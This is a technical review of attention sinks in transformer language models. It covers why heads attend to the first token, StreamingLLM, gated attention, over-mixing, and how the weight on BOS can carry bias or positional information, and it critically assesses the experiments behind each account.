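The sink also sets a threshold for other tokens' logits. If a head has 100 visible tokens, with a logit of 6 for position zero and 0 for irrelevant tokens, position zero gets 80 per cent of the attention when there is no match. A matching token with a logit of 10 gets 98 per cent, and the head becomes active. A weak match with a logit of 3 gets only 4 per cent, compared with 17 per cent if position zero also had a logit of 0.

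### The [SEP] test in BERT

Clark and colleagues suggested this explanation in 2019 for BERT, where the main target is the [SEP] marker. They found that [SEP] attends almost entirely to itself and the other [SEP], whereas it should attend broadly over its text if it were collecting information about that text for other heads to read.

They then calculated how much a small change in each attention weight would change BERT's loss on masked words. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for that attention become very small. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to a head's output at position $i$, the gradient for a single weight is

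$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_{i,j}} = g_i \cdot (v_j W_O).$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to an attention weight is small if the value $v_j$ is small, or if the head writes it in a direction that hardly affects the loss. Both cases fit the no-op account. But the gradient only measures the effect of slightly changing one weight while the others stay fixed, so it doesn't show what would happen if a head lost its sink and had to give that attention to other tokens.

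### Dropping the first tokens from memory

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) encountered that situation in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* while trying to make language models handle endless input. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and this store grows as a conversation gets longer. Keeping only the most recent tokens limits its size, but prediction collapsed as soon as the first tokens dropped out.

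Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a book when it kept only the 1,024 most recent tokens in memory, and 5.40 when it kept the first four tokens and the 1,020 most recent ones. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the low perplexity did not depend on their meaning. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the tokens' absolute position matters, but early layers could equally have given the line breaks the same state they give the first token.

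The next table shows perplexity on 400,000 tokens from books, by the number of initial tokens kept. Llama-2-7B kept a total of 4,096 tokens in memory, and the other models kept 2,048.

| Model | None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
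| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Removing position zero does damage because the softmax rescales the remaining weights to sum to one. If position zero holds 95 per cent of a head's attention, removing it multiplies every other weight by 20. In the example above, the output rises from at most 0.073 to 0.5, and the same happens in many heads at once. Removing the token also removes its value, but losing a value close to zero matters little, so the harm must come mostly from the redistributed attention.

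Xiao and colleagues turned this into a method called StreamingLLM, which keeps four initial tokens and a moving window of recent ones. It numbers positions by their place in memory rather than in the text, so that distances never exceed those seen in training. The models stayed stable over 4 million tokens but could not recall anything that had left the window. The four initial tokens stabilise attention but do not summarise the missing text.

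Xiao and colleagues recommend keeping four initial tokens because they think models without a consistent first token learn to use several as sinks. The table supports this only for Llama-2-7B. One token was enough in the other three models, including Pythia, which has no BOS token. Xiao and colleagues also trained two models with 160 million parameters, one of them with a dedicated sink token at the start of every training text. That model needed only the sink token to reach a perplexity of 18.01. The ordinary model reached 18.49 with one initial token and 18.05 with two or four, so the benefit was small.

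### Heads that are active on some inputs and dormant on others

If attending to position zero switches a head off, the same head should do it on some inputs and not on others. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) introduces a task that makes this easy to see. Each sequence starts with BOS and continues with characters, each normally drawn according to the one before it. After any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character instead copies the one before the trigger.

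A one-layer model with a single head learned the task almost perfectly. The head attended to the previous token at a trigger and defaulted to BOS, which had the smallest value vector, at the other 61 characters. When the researchers removed the head's output, the model failed at copying but predicted everything else as well as before.

Guo and colleagues also used a simplified version of this model to explain why the sink's value becomes small. At an ordinary character the feed-forward block already gives the right probabilities, so whatever the head adds is an error. If BOS has a logit of $\alpha$ and the other $M$ tokens have 0, the unwanted weight is

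$$\frac{M}{e^{\alpha} + M} \approx M e^{-\alpha}$$

for large $\alpha$. The excess loss grows with the square of the error, so it is proportional to $e^{-2\alpha}$, and so is the speed at which gradient descent raises $\alpha$. Solving $d\alpha/dt = c\,e^{-2\alpha}$ for training time $t$ gives

$$\alpha(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log t + \text{constant}.$$

The logit keeps growing, but more and more slowly. Ten times as much training adds about 1.15 to it and cuts the unwanted weight to roughly a third. The value vector of BOS enters almost every prediction, so training also removes any part of it that would disturb those predictions. More weight on BOS therefore favours a smaller value vector, which in turn makes BOS a better place to put weight.

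The theory doesn't require a sink, because its equations have a minimum for every $\alpha$, even a small one, as long as the value of BOS compensates exactly. But the trained models ended up with large logits. During the training of OLMo-7B, a much larger open model, attention to the sink tokens in layer 24 rose early to between 90 and 100 per cent, and their values shrank over the following tens of thousands of steps.

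Guo and colleagues found the same switching in Llama-2-7B. Head 25 in layer 16 attends mostly to the first token on Wikipedia articles but to other tokens on code from GitHub. Setting the head's output to zero clearly raised the loss on code but barely changed it on Wikipedia.

The condition can be very narrow. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma-7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and to BOS otherwise. In the plotted text, the apostrophe has the largest value and BOS the smallest, so the head writes a lot right after an apostrophe and very little elsewhere.

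### How many heads a model can do without

The Llama-2 experiment removed one head, but Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, removed many at once from 14 models of the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They compared 12 measures of inactivity, including average attention to the first token, the size of the value vectors and the size of the head's output. For each input, they zeroed the output of every head that a measure classed as inactive, then checked accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

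When heads were chosen by their attention to the first token, an average of 4.61 per cent could be removed before accuracy fell by more than 1 per cent. Choosing them by the best of the other 11 measures for each model raised this to 12.18 per cent. The best measure overall was the average length of a head's output relative to the other heads in its layer, which came first in 8 of the 14 models.

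| Model | Removable by first-token attention (%) | Removable by best other measure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56 | 17.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.01 | 10.97 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.46 | 19.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.25 | 7.54 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04 | 9.88 |

The comparison somewhat favours the alternatives, because it sets one measure against the best of 11, picked separately for each model, but this can't explain a gap as large as the one in OLMo-2. The removed heads changed with each input, so a head could be off for one question and on for the next. The figures therefore don't mean that 12 per cent of heads are useless.

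Attention to the first token is a poor criterion for whether a head is switched off. A head can have a small output without attending there, for example by attending to several other tokens with small values. A head can also attend there heavily while the rest of its attention carries something useful, which fits with ablations in which some sink-heavy heads mattered. In Llama-3.1-8B, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set each measure to pick about 10 per cent of heads. Except for a rescaled version of first-token attention, fewer than a fifth of the heads picked by any other measure were also among those with the most first-token attention, compared with about a tenth expected by chance.

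The criterion also depends heavily on the text. To pick 15 per cent of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the cutoff had to be 0.265 of a head's attention on one benchmark but only 0.077 on MMLU. So on MMLU, 85 per cent of the heads gave the first token less than 8 per cent of their attention. Most of the heads the criterion picked there may not have been position-zero heads, so its failure is weak evidence against the no-op account. The corresponding cutoffs for output length stayed between 0.435 and 0.473 of the layer average on all three benchmarks.

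### Limiting over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that the main benefit of switching a head off is that it stops moving information between tokens. Attention averages vectors, and many layers of averaging can make the tokens' representations too similar to be useful, which they call over-mixing. In a simplified network with only attention and no residual stream, the differences between tokens shrink exponentially with depth. These differences shrink much more slowly in real transformers, but the risk of over-mixing grows with the number of layers and the length of the text.

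They measure mixing by how much a small change to token $i$ at the input can alter token $j$ after $L$ layers. Ignoring normalisation and treating the attention weights as fixed, they prove that

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \;\le\; C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \;\prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \bar{a}^{(\ell)}.$$

In this formula, $v$ is a token's whole representation. A path picks one position in each layer, starting at $i$ and ending at $j$. Each factor $\bar a$ is the attention along one step of the path, summed over all heads, with an extra term for steps that stay at the same token. The constant $C$ is an upper bound on how much one layer can amplify a change.

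Suppose every head spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens. Each step from one token to another then contributes a factor of 0.01 per head. If the heads instead give 95 per cent of their attention to position zero and divide the rest evenly over the other 99 tokens, each step between those tokens contributes about 0.0005, which is about 20 times less. A path with two such steps shrinks by a factor of about 400. In a causal model, a change to a later token can't spread through position zero, because position zero can't attend to later tokens. In an encoder, it could spread through [CLS].

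Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a short biography of Shakespeare and followed the effect through the layers of Gemma-7B. With BOS at the start, the change spread to few other tokens. Without BOS, it altered the representations much more, and attention patterns became smoother. In a separate test with sums of increasing length, the tokens' final vectors were also more alike without BOS, and the difference grew with prompt length.

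These results match the prediction, but removing BOS may have broken the model. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with BOS always in first position, and removing it afterwards raised their loss from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma-7B depends on BOS similarly, the extra mixing could be one of many symptoms of a model that no longer works properly. The main test also used only one pair of texts.

One experiment varied only the length of the training texts, using models with about 120 million parameters trained on 5 billion tokens each. Models trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost no sink, and the sink grew stronger with length. This supports the over-mixing account, but the simpler no-op account predicts it too, because a longer text contains more irrelevant tokens, which makes a default position more useful for a head with nothing to read. All the models had similar validation losses,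 so the lack of a sink did not noticeably harm the short-context models.

**Model size.** The third prediction is that larger models should have stronger sinks. In three Llama 3.1 models, Barbero and colleagues counted the heads that gave BOS more than 0.8 of their attention on average over 170 texts. The last column shows roughly how many heads fell short of that threshold.

| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads above 0.8 (%) | Remaining heads |
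|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46.0 | 550 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.5 | 1,360 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.3 | 3,500 |

The last row shows that 78.3 per cent of heads in Llama 3.1 405B give BOS more than 0.8 of their attention, so BOS receives at least about 63 per cent of all attention. The paper's introduction says that almost 80 per cent of the attention goes to BOS, but that figure is a share of heads.

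The percentages rise with size, as predicted. But the number of heads below the threshold also rises more than sixfold from the smallest model to the largest. A large model may just have many specialised heads, each relevant to few texts, as with the apostrophe head. Depth, heads per layer and total size all increase together in these three models, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

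Barbero and colleagues suggest that sinks may be necessary for capable models with long contexts. Some of their results count against this, at least for small models. When they let each token attend only to its own document and used no BOS token, 28 per cent of heads had a sink, using a lower threshold of 0.3. When they also kept BOS in the first position and let every token attend to it, 91 per cent did. Both models had the same validation loss, 2.67.

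### Other ways to abstain

A direct test of the off-switch idea is to give heads a different switch and see whether they still use position zero. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, did this with gated attention, in which the gate takes values between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token's vector $x_i$:

$$\text{out}'_i = \text{out}_i \odot \sigma(x_i W_g).$$

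Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $W_g$ is a learned matrix, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry.

They compared several gates in models trained on 400 billion tokens. Each model had 15 billion parameters, with about 2.5 billion active for each token.

| Gate | Attention to first token (%) | Average gate value | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | – | 6.026 |
| On the output, entry by entry | 4.8 | 0.116 | 5.761 |
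| On the output, one number per head | 7.3 | 0.172 | 5.792 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1 | 0.271 | 5.801 |
| On the values, before averaging | 29.7 | 0.221 | 5.820 |
| On the output, the same for every input | 36.4 | 0.335 | 5.917 |
| On the output, limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1 | 0.653 | 5.900 |

The sink nearly disappears only when each head has its own gate, the gate depends on the current token, and the gate can close. The gate in the last row works in the same way as the best one except that it can't go below 0.5, and the sink is almost as strong as with no gate. A gate on the values fails because it depends on the token that a head reads from, so it can't switch the head off for one query and leave it on for another. These results are strong evidence that ordinary heads use the first token to reduce their output.

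The gate that can't close leaves the sink in place and still achieves nearly half of the improvement in perplexity (0.126 out of 0.265), so these results do not show that the sink harms the model. Qiu and colleagues attribute the 0.126 gain to the nonlinear step that any gate adds between the value and output matrices. Extra parameters explain less, because using the same number of parameters for more attention heads instead lowered perplexity only to 5.953.

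Long texts gave a similarly mixed result. Qiu and colleagues trained a gated and an ordinary model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, to handle 32,000 tokens. At that length, the gated model scored 79.8 on a long-context benchmark and the ordinary one 79.5. The researchers then extended the context to 128,000 tokens by adjusting RoPE without further training, and the scores at that length were 58.8 and 31.7. The ordinary model may have done worse because the adjustment disturbs the match between queries and the sink's key, whereas a gate doesn't depend on RoPE.

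Another approach puts the switch inside the softmax. An extra term in the denominator lets the weights add up to less than one:

$$a_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{i,m}}}.$$

With $b = 0$, the extra term is 1, and the formula is known as softmax-off-by-one. It is equivalent to adding an imaginary token whose key and value are both zero. But if 1,000 visible tokens all have logits of 0, their weights still add up to 99.9 per cent. To bring the total down to 5 per cent, every logit has to fall to about −9.9. If $b$ is learned for each head, training can raise $b$ to about 9.9 instead.

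Xiao and colleagues tested the fixed version in a third model with 160 million parameters. It still did better when they kept several real initial tokens in memory. Perplexity was 19.90 with one and 18.01 with four. Learned versions seem to work better. Gu and colleagues removed the sink from position zero by adding a key whose value is zero, and this key behaves much like a learned $b$ that can vary with the query.

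Together, these designs suggest that heads need some way to switch off, and that they use position zero because it is the one available in a standard transformer. The success of gates also fits the over-mixing account, because a silenced head moves no information between tokens. The designs show that a model can be good without attending heavily to its first token. But a model that has already learned to rely on that token can fail when the initial tokens are no longer in memory.

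### Retraining position-zero heads in BLOOM

If heads that attend to position zero are mostly idle, retraining them might add useful capacity. Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, tried this with BLOOM, a family of open language models that use ALiBi. In four models with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, 31 to 44 per cent of heads gave position zero most of their attention. Schallon considers these heads defective and calls them collapsed.

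Schallon replaced the query, key and value weights of the collapsed heads in BLOOM-1b7 with random ones and set their output weights to zero, so that they initially added nothing. Schallon then trained only these heads. After two rounds, 379 of the model's 384 heads, up from 242, gave position zero less than half of their attention and had normally varied patterns. Training the same heads without resetting them first did not change their classification, even after 15 passes through the data.

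The heads became active, but the model didn't become better overall. Perplexity on the training texts fell from 16.99 to 15.10, while perplexity on 12 other prompts rose from 21.45 to 28.76. Another version, trained on C4 web text, improved from 32.42 to 29.30 on unseen C4 texts but worsened to 29.59 on the 12 prompts. Schallon interprets this as specialisation in the training material. Ordinary fine-tuning on C4 might produce the same gain, and without that comparison the improvement can't be credited to the revived heads.

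The explanation for the collapse is also doubtful. The affected heads are mostly the high-numbered ones in each layer, and Schallon attributes this to ALiBi giving them the steepest distance penalties, but the formula in the paper gives them the gentlest. In a layer of 16 heads, ALiBi subtracts about 71 from the logit of a token 100 steps back in head 0, 3.1 in head 9 and 0.4 in head 15. Heads with steep penalties can hardly attend to position zero once a text is more than a few tokens long. The sinks therefore appear in the heads that can still attend to position zero, as one would expect if heads attend to it because it is a useful default.

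Schallon classified the heads with a single diagnostic prompt, though he reports stable results with other prompts. A head that is dormant on prose but active on code, like the one in Llama-2-7B, could look collapsed in such a test, and resetting it would erase what it does on code.

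## What position zero tells later tokens

Under a causal mask, position zero has no information about the tokens after it. A head can attend to it to add almost nothing to the residual stream, but a fixed first token can also supply a constant vector that later tokens add to their residual streams. It can also help later tokens count the tokens before them, because its share of attention can depend on how many other tokens the head can attend to.

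### A constant added to every token

For a query at position $i$, a head's weighted average splits into a part from position zero and a part from everything else:

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\,v_j \;=\; a_{i,0}\,v_0 \;+\; \sum_{1 \le j \le i} a_{i,j}\,v_j .$$

If BOS is always at position zero, $v_0$ is the same in every text. If the head also gives $v_0$ a weight of about 0.95 at every query, the first term hardly changes from token to token. It then acts as a bias, a constant the network adds regardless of its input. Sun and colleagues proposed this interpretation in their work on massive activations.

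A bias can matter even if each head contributes little to it. A value vector of length 0.05 with an attention weight of 0.95 adds less than 0.05 to one head's output. But 30 heads writing in the same direction would together add about 1.4, more than one ordinary value vector of length 1.

*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) tested how constant this term is. Across eight prompts that started with BOS, the vector at position zero was identical in every measured layer of Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. The paper also compared each head's output at position 64 across prompts. In Llama 3.2 1B, the average cosine similarity was 0.66 for the 10% of heads that attend most to position zero and 0.14 for the 10% that attend least. In Mistral, the figures were 0.49 and 0.06.

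In Qwen2.5-3B, which has no BOS token, the heads that attend most to position zero were no more consistent than the others (0.40 against 0.49). In a second test, Ruscio and colleagues changed only the first token of a prompt. For head L5H10, which gives position zero nearly all of its attention, the first token's identity explained 91 per cent of the variation along the output's main direction. This shows that the head can pass on which token came first. But the variation had no other possible source, and the percentage doesn't measure how large it was.

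One of their results conflicts with the work on how the sink forms. When they replaced BOS with an uncommon token in Llama 3.2 1B, no head gave position zero more than 5 per cent of its attention on average. Peng and colleagues found that more than 90 per cent of heads from layer 2 onwards kept their sink without BOS. The two studies used different texts and measures, but neither difference obviously explains the conflict.

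Vision models can have both silent sinks and sinks that act as a bias. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) divides the sinks in a large CLIP image model into "NOP" sinks, which have short value vectors, and "broadcast" sinks, which have longer ones. The broadcast sinks add a nearly rank-one update, so every token receives nearly the same vector, scaled by that token's own weight.

### Testing the bias in models for video and sound

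Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, studied the bias in language models that take video, sound and text together. They identified sinks by their massive activations, which usually picked out one token per layer. In their detailed statistics for Qwen2.5-Omni, that token is at index 2, not position zero, but it can still attend to at most two earlier tokens.

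They first removed heads one at a time and measured accuracy on AVHBench, which tests whether sound misleads a model about what is in the picture and whether the picture misleads it about the sound.

| Head removed | Attention to the sink | Change on picture questions (%) | Change on sound questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L15H3 | 0.76 | +0.88 | +0.48 |
| L18H12 | 0.66 | +0.26 | +0.87 |
| L11H6 | 0.70 | +0.62 | +0.09 |
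| L24H10 | 0.78 | −3.43 | −0.48 |
| L16H14 | 0.88 | −2.55 | −0.13 |
| L14H12 | 0.75 | −1.32 | −0.44 |

Removing heads with similar attention to the sink had opposite effects, so a head's attention to the sink doesn't predict whether the model depends on that head. This agrees with the ablations by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues. The result is weaker evidence about the sink's value vector, because removing a head also removes whatever it reads from other tokens. L16H14, for example, still places 12 per cent of its attention on other tokens.

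Next, Yoo and colleagues set the largest entries of the sink's key to zero, which removed most of the attention to the sink. Accuracy fell on two sets of questions about videos in both Qwen2.5-Omni and a second model, video-SALMONN2+.

| Key entries set to zero | Qwen, AVUT | Qwen, DailyOmni | SALMONN, AVUT | SALMONN, DailyOmni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.79 | 54.14 | 56.73 | 51.71 |
| Largest | 61.31 | 48.62 | 51.07 | 37.76 |
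| Largest 5 | 59.94 | 47.28 | 40.16 | 25.98 |
| Largest 10 | 58.87 | 45.45 | 37.82 | 25.90 |

They conclude that the sink's key carries meaningful information despite its small size. But the drop doesn't show that the bias is useful. Attention that leaves the sink has to go to other tokens, so we would expect the same damage even if the sink were only an off switch.

The rotation experiment tests the value vector more directly. For every token except the sink, it turns each head's output $o$ towards the sink's value $\bar v$:

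$$\hat o = o + \gamma\, g\, \frac{o \cdot \bar v}{\lVert \bar v \rVert^2}\, \bar v, \qquad g = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\max(0, c)}{0.1}\right).$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between $o$ and $\bar v$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The method then rescales $\hat o$ to the original length of $o$. With $\gamma = 3$, the setting for Qwen2.5-Omni, a cosine of 0.3 rises to about 0.78. An output that points away from the sink's value does not change.

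Yoo and colleagues also rotated outputs towards other vectors to test whether the direction matters. The table gives average accuracy over five runs of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni.

| Rotation towards | OmniBench | AVUT | AVHBench | DailyOmni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.2 | 60.2 | 64.4 | 55.0 |
| The sink's value | 40.9 | 61.1 | 64.8 | 55.8 |
| A random video token's value | 36.4 | 56.5 | 61.0 | 46.6 |
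| A random text token's value | 36.6 | 53.4 | 61.8 | 44.5 |
| The head-mean direction | 22.5 | 26.2 | 55.2 | 26.0 |

The sink's direction is clearly special, since large rotations towards other directions do serious harm. It is less certain that rotating towards the sink helps, because the gains are between 0.4 and 0.9 points and accuracy typically varied by 0.5 to 0.7 points between runs. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this rotation raised accuracy on two of the four tests and slightly lowered it on the other two. It may avoid serious harm simply because most outputs already contain a share of the sink's value, so a larger share resembles something the model often encounters.

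After rotation, attention to the sink fell by about 0.02 in Qwen2.5-Omni. Yoo and colleagues suggest that tokens no longer need to attend to the sink once they have received the bias another way. The drop is consistent with this explanation, but it is small.

They also relaxed the causal mask to let the sink attend to the whole input. The sink's head outputs stayed nearly identical, and accuracy rose by 0.09 to 0.25 points across two models and two tests. The best version, which relaxed the mask once at layer 5, raised AVHBench accuracy from 70.91 to 71.25, while starting at layer 3 lowered it to 70.67. These gains are too small to show that the sink had become a summary of the input.

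OutRo, the full method, combines rotation with a single relaxation of the mask. Its largest gain on video questions was 2.18 points, on AVHBench with the 7-billion-parameter model, and most of the other gains were below one point. The results on text were clearer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, OutRo raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 76.0 to 77.6 per cent and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 59.0 to 61.4 per cent, averaged over five runs.

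A last experiment ranked the video and audio tokens using the sink's query at layer 5 and discarded the lowest-ranked ones. Keeping only the top 20 per cent gave an accuracy of 71.38, slightly above the 70.91 with all of them, while random pruning lowered accuracy. If the sink is again at index 2, its query depends on at most the first three tokens of the input. The same query, computed without any information from the video, would then pick out useful tokens in every video.

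Yoo and colleagues call the shared direction a "global signal". It is global because it reaches every token, and it doesn't have to carry any information about the input as a whole.

### Counting with the first token

A head can also use the first token to measure how far a text has progressed. If it attends evenly to all tokens so far, and the first token has a value of 1 while the rest have 0, as in the earlier example for models without position encodings, its output at the $i$-th token, counting from one, is $1/i$. That is 0.5 at the second token and 0.01 at the hundredth. The first token only has to be recognisable, because the softmax already gives each of the $i$ tokens a weight of $1/i$.

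The difference between neighbouring outputs is $1/(i(i+1))$, which shrinks quickly. A head that prefers the first token spreads the signal over a longer stretch. If that token's logit leads all the others by $\ell$, its weight becomes

$$\frac{e^{\ell}}{e^{\ell} + i - 1}.$$

The table compares even attention with a lead of 6.9, for which $e^{\ell}$ is about 1,000.

| Token | Weight, even attention | Drop to next token | Weight, lead of 6.9 | Drop to next token |
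|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.997 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.91 | 0.0008 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.50 | 0.00025 |

At the thousandth token, the head with the lead distinguishes neighbouring positions about 250 times better than the head without it, so a position-zero head could in principle act as a long-range counter. In a trained model, however, the other logits vary with the words in the text, and this variation can easily hide a drop of 0.00025 in attention weight from one token to the next.

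### Models without position encodings

The count is most useful to a model with no other source of position. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* that the first layer of such a model can recover absolute positions. In their construction, the first entry of every token's embedding is 1, and the second is 1 only for BOS. The key matrix selects the first entry, so all the keys are identical and attention is even. The value matrix selects the second entry, so the attention average is $1/i$. The output matrix writes this value into an empty third entry, and the feed-forward block computes the position from it.

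Their second theorem shows that later layers can turn absolute positions into relative ones. One simple way is to give a query at position $i$ the entries $(-i, 1)$ and a key at position $j$ the entries $(1, j)$. Their dot product is $j - i$, which favours nearby tokens as ALiBi's penalty does.

The theorems prove only that suitable weights exist. To see what training produces, Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the attention patterns of models with different positional encodings. Models without positional encodings had patterns most similar to those of models with T5's learned distance biases, and least similar to those of models with absolute embeddings or RoPE. Models without encodings also matched or outperformed those using the T5 method on short tasks such as copying and sorting, when the test inputs were up to twice as long as the training inputs.

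*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) disputes the advantage over absolute embeddings. It points out that the absolute-embedding models in that comparison were never trained on the higher positions. In its own experiments, where training covered all positions, absolute embeddings did better. Models without encodings did poorly on an induction task, even after an extensive search of training settings.

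Induction is hard to implement with a $1/i$ signal because it requires a step of exactly one token. The signals at tokens 99 and 100 differ by only 1/9,900. If the logit depends linearly on the signal, the head would have to multiply the signal by 39,600 to separate the two tokens' logits by 4. The same multiplier would produce enormous differences between the logits of the first few tokens.

In the models that Haviv and colleagues trained without encodings, position was also harder to read at later tokens, and the lack of an encoding seems to hurt more in longer texts. Perplexity was higher without encodings than with ALiBi by 0.33 for texts of 256 tokens and by 0.81 for texts of 2,048. It was higher than with learned embeddings by 0.04 and 0.15 at the same lengths. A fading count would produce this trend, although position could also be more useful in longer texts for other reasons.

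Positional information can also emerge without a recognisable first token. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* attributes it to the similarity of nearby embeddings, which averaging could produce. If a head averages independent value vectors of equal length, its outputs at tokens $i$ and $j$, with $i < j$, have an expected cosine of roughly $\sqrt{i/j}$, because the longer average includes every vector in the shorter one. The cosine is 0.95 for tokens 10 and 11 and 0.32 for tokens 10 and 100, so neighbouring tokens get similar vectors without any token needing a special role. Here too, the differences between neighbours shrink later in the sequence.

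### What the weight on BOS can reveal

In the equation at the start of this section, $v_0$ is constant, but its weight $a_{i,0}$ depends on the query and on the keys of all visible tokens. Suppose a head attends to earlier copies of the current token. It might give BOS a weight of 0.95 when there is no earlier copy and 0.05 when there is one. The amount of $v_0$ in the head's output then indicates to later layers whether the token has appeared before, even though BOS contains no information about the text.

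GPT-2 small seems to use such a weight to track position when it writes acronyms. In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) gave the model 800 prompts such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (", which should continue with "WVZ". They built the prompts from unusual combinations of nouns so that the model couldn't rely on memorised acronyms. When they kept eight of the model's 144 heads and replaced the output of each of the others with its average, the model still matched its full performance.

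Four of the eight heads, called letter mover heads, attend to the capital letter that the model needs next and copy it to the output. The strongest is head 8.11. The model can use the letters it has already written to find the second and third capitals, but it has written none when it predicts the first, so it has to identify that capital by position.

García-Carrasco and colleagues tested two possible sources of position information for GPT-2's head 8.11: the position embeddings and the attention weight on BOS, which generally falls as a text goes on. Swapping the position embeddings of the first and third capitals barely changed the head's attention. Swapping the weights that these capitals gave to BOS in earlier heads had a much larger effect. Together, the two swaps changed the model's average prediction for the first letter from the first capital to the third.

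Swapping the weights of two neighbouring capitals had little effect. The researchers suggest that those capitals are too close together for the swap to cause much confusion, and the $1/i$ rule shows why. With BOS in front, the three capitals are the third, fifth and seventh tokens, so attention spread evenly would give BOS a weight of 0.33, 0.20 and 0.14 respectively, with the largest difference between the first and third capitals.

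This is good causal evidence that later heads use the weight on BOS, because the intervention changes only two numbers in each affected head. But the researchers chose those heads by how much the same swap hurt the model's predictions, which makes the combined effect look stronger than it would for typical heads. All the prompts also have the same short structure, where a count is most precise.

### The first tokens as anchors

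Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, measured how position information spreads through longer texts. They averaged the residual-stream vectors at each position over 32,000 texts. The average is the positional vector, and the rest of each token's vector is specific to its text. They applied the method to versions of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, that had been trained further with different position encodings.

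After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had distinct positional vectors, but by layer 7 every position did. In a version with a sliding window of 512 tokens, the number of distinct vectors grew by about 512 with each layer, as expected if positional information starts at the first tokens and moves at most one window per layer.

To test whether the first tokens are the source, Dong and colleagues removed parts of the early tokens' vectors from attention. They then measured the cosine similarity between the old and new positional vectors of tokens after the 256th.

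| Part removed | From tokens | Similarity, no encoding | Perplexity, no encoding | Similarity, RoPE | Perplexity, RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 7.56 | 1 | 6.06 |
| Value | 1–4 | −0.16 | >1,000 | 0.84 | 11.98 |
| Value | 4–256 | 0.98 | 8.97 | 0.99 | 6.44 |
| Positional vector | 1–4 | −0.18 | >1,000 | 0.85 | 12.28 |
| Text-specific part | 1–4 | 1.00 | 8.20 | 1.00 | 6.63 |

Later tokens depend heavily on what the first four tokens have in common across texts, and very little on which words they are. Removing that shared part makes performance collapse in a model without position encodings and about doubles perplexity in a model with RoPE.

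The second row also counts against the idea that the first tokens only absorb attention. Removing a token from memory directly moves attention to other tokens, but deleting only its value does not. If the values of the first four tokens were negligible, deleting them should have had almost no effect. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of position zero from that of the next three tokens, or the effect of the bias from that of the count.

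The anchors also stop working beyond the lengths a model was trained on. Past 2,048 tokens, the version without positional encodings produced positional vectors unlike any it had produced before, and its attention to the initial tokens changed sharply.

### How the softmax leaks position under RoPE

RoPE makes a head's logits depend on distance alone, as long as the queries and keys contain no position information themselves. Even so, Ruscio and colleagues point out, the attention weights depend on absolute position. If the logit at distance $d$ is $f(d)$, the weight is

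$$a_{i,j} = \frac{e^{f(i-j)}}{Z_i}, \qquad Z_i = \sum_{d=0}^{i} e^{f(d)},$$

with positions counted from zero. The numerator depends only on distance, but the denominator gains a term with every new token. For even attention, $Z_i = i + 1$, which is the count from earlier. For a local head whose logits fall by 0.5 per token, $Z_i$ is 1 at position 0, about 2.33 at position 4 and never more than 2.54. Such a head carries position information for only the first few tokens.

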